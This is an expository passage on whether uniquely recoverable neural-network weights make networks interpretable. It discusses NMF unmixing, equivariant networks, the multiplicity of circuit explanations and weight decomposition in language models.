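In that example, only one pair of filters fits the training data (up to scale), but such filters did not produce the data. Malgouyres and Landsberg connect uniqueness with interpretation. In their introduction, they write that stably defined features seem to be the minimal condition for interpretation, which would make stability necessary. In their abstract, they also treat stability as sufficient, writing that successful learning leads to "stably defined features and therefore interpretable layers".

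The case that unique recovery is necessary is strongest when someone infers the weights from data. The only evidence for the weights is then how well they fit the data, so solutions that fit equally well have equal support.

### Reading the weights of one network

Someone who already has the trained network can look at its weights. The scalar networks with weights (2, 3) and (1, 6) both compute 6x, but the hidden node's value is 2x in the first and x in the second. We can confirm this difference by intervening, since raising the hidden value by 1 raises the output by 3 in the first network and by 6 in the second.

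The statement "this node holds 2x" can therefore be true of one network even when the parameters aren't unique, but we can't treat it as a fact about the data or expect it to hold in the next training run. That is enough for an engineer who wants to know why a particular network made a mistake, but not for a scientist who trained the network to learn how the data arose.

### What all solutions share

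The scientist could instead interpret only what is the same in every solution. For example, suppose a network has one input for each of four items (a pea, a rose, a dog and a carp) and three outputs, "alive", "plant" and "animal". Its end-to-end map has the rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). This matrix has two non-zero singular values, about 2.45 and 1.41. The input direction for the larger one is (1, 1, 1, 1), which all four items share, and for the smaller one it is (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates plants from animals.

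Every network that computes this map has these singular vectors, even one whose hidden activities form the shape of an elephant, as in the example by Braun and colleagues. All solutions also share some properties of the hidden layer. For example, a linear decoder can always determine from the hidden activities whether an item is a plant, since the second layer already does this.

Singular vectors still depend on the units of the inputs. For the map x₁ + x₂, the singular vector gives both inputs equal weight. If we record x₁ in millimetres instead of centimetres, the map becomes 0.1x₁ + x₂, and the singular vector points almost entirely along x₂.

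A more serious objection is that this approach does not explain the intermediate steps. According to the definition in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a mechanistic explanation must refer to real entities within the model and identify a step-by-step causal chain, but the end-to-end map has no steps.

The steps matter whenever the network itself changes. The two networks described earlier both return their input, but one has the hidden values x₁ and x₂ and the other has x₁ + x₂ and x₂. If we delete the second hidden node, the first network outputs (x₁, 0) and the second outputs (x₁ + x₂, 0). Nobody could predict this difference from the function alone. We therefore need uniqueness to infer the steps from the function, but not to describe the steps of a network we can inspect.

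### Unique factors in the wrong architecture

The argument for sufficiency has a gap because the stability theorem assumes a known family of functions. For example, two architectures could have produced the end-to-end filter (1, 1, 2, 2).

| Architecture | First filter | Second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours first | (1, 1) on adjacent entries | (1, 2) on entries two apart |
| Neighbours last | (1, 2) on entries two apart | (1, 1) on adjacent entries |

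Both architectures pass the impulse test, so each has unique and stable filters. But an analyst who assumes the first architecture will report that the process begins by adding neighbouring entries, while one who assumes the second will report that it ends with that step. The two architectures can represent exactly the same maps, so input and output data cannot settle the disagreement. A single layer with four free weights would also fit the data, and it has no intermediate steps to interpret.

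Data can rule out some architectures. For example, neither of these two can produce (1, 1, 2, 3). A good fit shows only that the assumed architecture could have produced the data.

### Separating materials in an image

Outside knowledge can justify the architecture. An established example is non-negative matrix factorisation, which writes a data matrix as a product of two matrices without negative entries. Zheng and colleagues note that researchers have studied the uniqueness of this factorisation to make the factors interpretable where a physical model explains the data, as in hyperspectral unmixing and audio source separation.

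A hyperspectral camera records the brightness of each pixel at many wavelengths. If a pixel shows half grass and half soil, its spectrum is approximately the average of the two materials' spectra. The data matrix is therefore W₂W₁, where each column of W₂ is the spectrum of one material and each column of W₁ lists the amounts of the materials in one pixel.

| Wavelength | Grass pixel | Soil pixel | Half-and-half pixel |
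|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

If negative numbers were allowed, any invertible Q would give another solution, as in a fully connected linear network. Banning them makes the two spectra unique up to order and scale. Any candidate spectrum must be a combination p·grass + q·soil. Only grass reflects light at wavelength 3, so p can't be negative, and only soil reflects light at wavelength 1, so q can't be negative either. Every candidate is therefore a mixture of grass and soil. The two candidates must also reproduce the pure grass pixel without negative amounts, which is possible only if one of them is grass. By the same argument, the other is soil.

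The argument works for any number of materials if each has one pixel to itself and one wavelength at which it alone reflects light. The pure pixels force all entries of Q to be non-negative, and the pure wavelengths do the same for Q⁻¹. Two matrices without negative entries can be inverses only if each has a single non-zero entry in every row, so Q can only reorder and rescale the materials. Zheng and colleagues cite another condition that can work, which limits the number of non-zero entries in each column of the right-hand factor. Here, that means each pixel contains only a few materials.

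Pure pixels alone don't guarantee a unique solution. If the spectra are (1, 2, 4) for grass and (3, 2, 1) for soil, we can subtract a fifth of the soil spectrum from the grass spectrum and get (0.4, 1.6, 3.8), which is still non-negative. The pure grass pixel can then be described as one unit of this new material plus 0.2 units of soil. To exclude this solution, we would have to assume that every material fills at least one pixel.

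The mathematics is the same whatever the data represent. If the three columns in the table were the sales of three books in three shops, the factors would be just as unique, but we would have no reason to believe that there are two types of customer and that the third shop attracts equal numbers of each. In the image, the factors have a meaning because spectra add in proportion to area, and because neither areas nor reflectances can be negative. Given this physical model, uniqueness lets us recover the spectra of the grass and soil. But if the model is wrong, for instance because light bounces off both grass and soil before it reaches the camera, the unique factors may not be the spectra of anything in the scene.

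### From a symmetric function to symmetric layers

Sometimes we can infer how the layers are organised without knowing what produced the data. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem that lets us do this in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*. A function is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in a corresponding way. For example, rotating a photograph should rotate the outline that a network draws around a cat. Invariance is the special case in which the output stays the same. For example, a classifier should give a photograph and its mirror image the same label.

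The theorem has three hypotheses.

1. The end-to-end function is exactly equivariant.
2. The parameters are identifiable up to symmetries of the hidden layers, at least in a smaller network that leaves out inactive and duplicate nodes.
3. Changing the weights of the first and last layers can have the same effect as transforming the input and output. In fully connected networks, this is possible for any linear transformation.

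The conclusion is that every layer is equivariant too, for some way of transforming the hidden layers.

The proof is easiest to follow for a network with tanh activations and no redundant nodes. Its hidden layers have only two kinds of symmetry, reordering the nodes and flipping their signs. Suppose the network's function stays the same when we swap its two inputs. Swapping the two columns of the first weight matrix has the same effect, so the new weights give the same function. Identifiability means that the new weights can differ from the old ones only by reordering and sign flips. Swapping the inputs therefore only rearranges the nodes of the first hidden layer, possibly with changes of sign. The weights of the later layers didn't change, so each later hidden layer must turn the rearrangement of its inputs into a rearrangement of its outputs, and the output layer must cancel the final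 rearrangement.

For example, the function

tanh(x₁ + 2x₂) + tanh(2x₁ + x₂)

stays the same when we swap x₁ and x₂, and the swap exchanges the two hidden nodes. If an analyst knows that a network of this type has a symmetric function and finds a first-layer node with incoming weights (1, 2), there must be another with weights (2, 1) or (−2, −1).

The proof needs one more step when there are several transformations, such as the four quarter-turns of an image. Each transformation has a unique rearrangement of the hidden nodes, so doing two transformations in succession must produce their two rearrangements in succession. The rearrangements therefore combine in the same way as the transformations.

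What we can learn from the theorem depends on the symmetries of the hidden layers. The theorem also covers linear networks whose hidden layers all have the same width, but in these networks the hidden transformation can be any invertible matrix. If G is the matrix that swaps the inputs, then any invertible W₁ satisfies W₁G = QW₁ with Q = W₁GW₁⁻¹, so we can't use the theorem to conclude anything about individual nodes.

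Unique recovery also doesn't apply to nodes that don't affect the output. Shahverdi and colleagues give the example of two hidden nodes with incoming weights (1, 1) and (2, 3) and outgoing weights −2 and 0. The function is symmetric in its two inputs even though the second node isn't. Setting that node's incoming weights to zero makes the layer symmetric without changing the function.

The theorem applies only where its assumption of identifiability holds. As of 2026, the identifiability results for ReLU networks have gaps, and identifiability is an open problem for deep networks with ordinary, nonlinear attention. The theorem also does not cover skip connections, which let a signal bypass a layer. Large language models use both attention and skip connections.

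Shahverdi and colleagues trained small four-layer networks on CIFAR10, either to reproduce the images or to classify them. In the second half of training, they added a penalty that encouraged the network's overall function to respect left-right mirroring but did not constrain the individual layers. They then found the linear map that best predicts the first layer's response to a mirrored input from its response to the original. The table shows the median relative errors of these predictions on new random-noise inputs.

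| Activation after the first layer | Task | Error for left-right mirroring | Error for up-down mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | Reproduce | 0.029 | 0.15 |
| Tanh | Classify | 0.077 | 0.48 |
| GELU | Reproduce | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| GELU | Classify | 0.19 | 0.56 |

The low errors for tanh are consistent with the theorem, but a general linear map is a weaker requirement than the rearrangement the theorem predicts. The filters are better evidence, since many in the tanh networks were symmetric or had a mirrored partner, sometimes with the opposite sign.

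GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, also satisfies σ(u) − σ(−u) = u. A pair of nodes can therefore pass a signal on as if there were no activation function, so the layer no longer has to rearrange nodes. The next layer's weights combine the pair, and after that layer the left-right errors fell to 0.11 and 0.064.

An analyst can use the theorem to conclude that a filter must have a mirrored partner, but not to determine whether the filter detects edges or fur. The theorem also doesn't predict which filters will be symmetric on their own and which will come in pairs.

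### Thousands of explanations for one small network

If unique recovery were enough for interpretation, a network whose weights we know exactly would have a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this using the standards of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks into understandable algorithms. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three nodes to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

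They searched for explanations in two ways. In one, they deleted nodes and connections and kept every remaining part, or circuit, that still computed XOR perfectly, which gave 85 circuits. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's nodes as logic gates that were consistent with the nodes' activity, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

The other search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of nodes that could represent their intermediate values. A group counted as a match only if changing its activity changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. The search found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

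As the width of the hidden layers rose from two nodes to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

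The circuit counts are high partly because the test was lenient. A circuit only had to give the right outputs and didn't have to be as small as possible, so one counted circuit could contain another.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a stricter test, comparing how circuits respond to interventions, identifies a unique circuit. Two nodes A and B each copy the input, and the output is "A or B". Each node alone reproduces the function, so A, B and both together are all valid circuits. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B. But if we switch off A, the full network still gives the correct output through B, while the circuit that contains only A fails. Only the circuit with both nodes responds to every such intervention as the full network does. The paper treats finding a set of interventions that restores uniqueness in larger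 networks as an open problem.

Interventions don't remove every ambiguity. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that we can change the basis of a circuit's hidden variable and adjust the functions around it without making the circuit less faithful. This is the same freedom as Q in a linear network, but it applies to the explanation instead of the weights.

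Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should want a unique explanation. Classical mechanics has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. An explanation that lets us predict and control a network may be good enough for many purposes. They doubt that simplicity can decide between explanations, and ask whether we should dismiss a completely different one because it uses one extra node.

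This comparison with mechanics works only if the competing explanations make the same predictions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices analysts make when looking for circuits, and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Analysts who made different but defensible choices would therefore reach explanations that differ in more than wording.

Separately trained networks may be more alike at a higher level of description. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes research on networks that learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. The networks consistently used the same general algorithm, but their particular representations varied with the random starting weights.

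### Groups of nodes in language models

The same questions arise in larger models. In one test in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected groups of 12 nodes from three small language models and measured the effect of all 4,096 subsets of each group. The models answered questions that need an intermediate step, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Replacing the 12 nodes' activity with their activity on a simpler question, whose answer is the intermediate step, was enough to make the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar".

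| Model | Questions where all 12 nodes changed the preferred answer | Of these, questions where two non-overlapping subsets each did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

Some questions needed only one node, and the most any question needed was eight. Non-overlapping alternatives were more common when the model had low confidence in its original answer, but Yavuz chose the cut-off for low confidence after seeing some of the data.

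This experiment tests whether one set of nodes is responsible for the network's output. The weights are known, so a negative result need not mean that we are missing information. If either of two groups of nodes can change the output, that redundancy is a fact about the network. The complete table of 4,096 effects is unique for the selected nodes, and ambiguity appears only when an analyst reports one subset as "the" circuit.

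Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a reproducible result can mean less than it seems to. In the smaller model Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 selected nodes to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27 per cent, while doing the same to 12 random nodes had almost no effect. The same node was the most influential for all ten questions and for ten new ones. However, the selected nodes' activity was nearly the same for every question, so replacing it with values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The model depends on this constant signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carries information about any particular city.

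### Representations up to a linear map

Other researchers ask whether two language models with the same behaviour must have the same internal representations. Many language models turn a text x into a vector f(x), give each possible next token y a vector g(y), and calculate the token's score as f(x)·g(y). For any invertible matrix Q, replacing f with Qf and g with (Qᵀ)⁻¹g leaves every score unchanged, so behaviour can determine the representations only up to an invertible linear transformation.

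*All or None* (2024) builds on earlier theorems showing that, under two conditions, models that assign equal probabilities have linearly related representations. The representations must have the same dimension in both models, and the vectors of at least one model must, roughly speaking, span the whole space. Equal probabilities mean that the difference between each token's score and the score of one fixed token is the same in both models, which gives one linear equation for f(x) per token. With enough independent equations, f(x) in one model is a fixed linear function of f(x) in the other. *All or None* shows how to relax both conditions.

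This is a weak kind of uniqueness, but it supports some interpretations. If a linear decoder can detect from one model's representations whether a text is in French, another linear decoder can do so in every equivalent model. If the vectors for two pairs of texts have the same difference, so that a − b = c − d, the differences remain equal after we multiply all four vectors by Q. Angles, lengths and the roles of individual nodes can change. The theorem applies to models that assign exactly the same next-token probabilities as each other, which two separately trained models won't do. It also covers only the representations that directly produce the scores, not those in earlier layers.

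### Splitting weights into components

Weight-decomposition methods aim to divide the known weights of one network into parts that each do one job. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method that looks for parts that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input.

Without such requirements, a matrix can be divided into parts in infinitely many ways. For example, the 2×2 identity matrix is the sum of a part that passes on x₁ and a part that passes on x₂. It is also the sum of two parts that pass on the components along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). If x₁ and x₂ are never both non-zero, each non-zero input needs one part of the first division but both parts of the second, so the first is better. If the inputs point equally often in every direction, neither is better. The best division of a fixed matrix therefore depends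 partly on the data.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) extended this approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It divided the model's 24 weight matrices into rank-one components, each of which reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. A second network estimates which components are necessary for each token. During training, the method switches off the other components, both in random combinations and in combinations chosen to change the model's output as much as possible, and penalises any change. About 10,000 components remained in use, with an average of 205 for each token.

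To test whether the result is unique, they repeated the decomposition from different random starting points. They matched each component in one run to the most similar component in another, then averaged the similarities, where 1 is a perfect match. They did the same for transcoders, which replace part of a layer with simple functions that imitate it.

| What they compared | Average similarity between runs |
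|---|---|
| Input directions of the components | 0.52 |
| Output directions of the components | 0.48 |
| Whole components | 0.28 |
| Transcoders trained to match the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Transcoders trained to match each layer's activity | 0.81 |

Untrained components score about 0.13 for single directions and 0.01 for whole components. The runs therefore agree far more than chance, but they don't find the same parts. The figure for whole components is low partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their input directions multiplied by the similarity of their output directions.

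The 0.81 for transcoders doesn't show that they have found the true parts either. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available functions from about 4,000 to 32,000, 57 per cent of the functions in the smaller set had more than one match in the larger set. For their own method, the figure was only 2.7 per cent after an eightfold increase. An analysis that is stable across random starts can therefore still change when the set of parts is larger.

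Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much agreement between runs matters. They think it quite possible that a network has a space of equally good sets of components rather than a single correct one, and they care more about whether the components behave like the original network. By that standard, their decomposition is only partly successful. With only the necessary components switched on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12 per cent of its training.

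Researchers can also choose the data deliberately. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) looks only for the components that process a chosen set of inputs, which takes much less computation than looking for all of them.

Bushnaq and colleagues also used their components to edit the model by hand and change how it predicts emotions. The edit's success is evidence that those components influence these predictions in this model, though another decomposition might have led to an equally successful edit.
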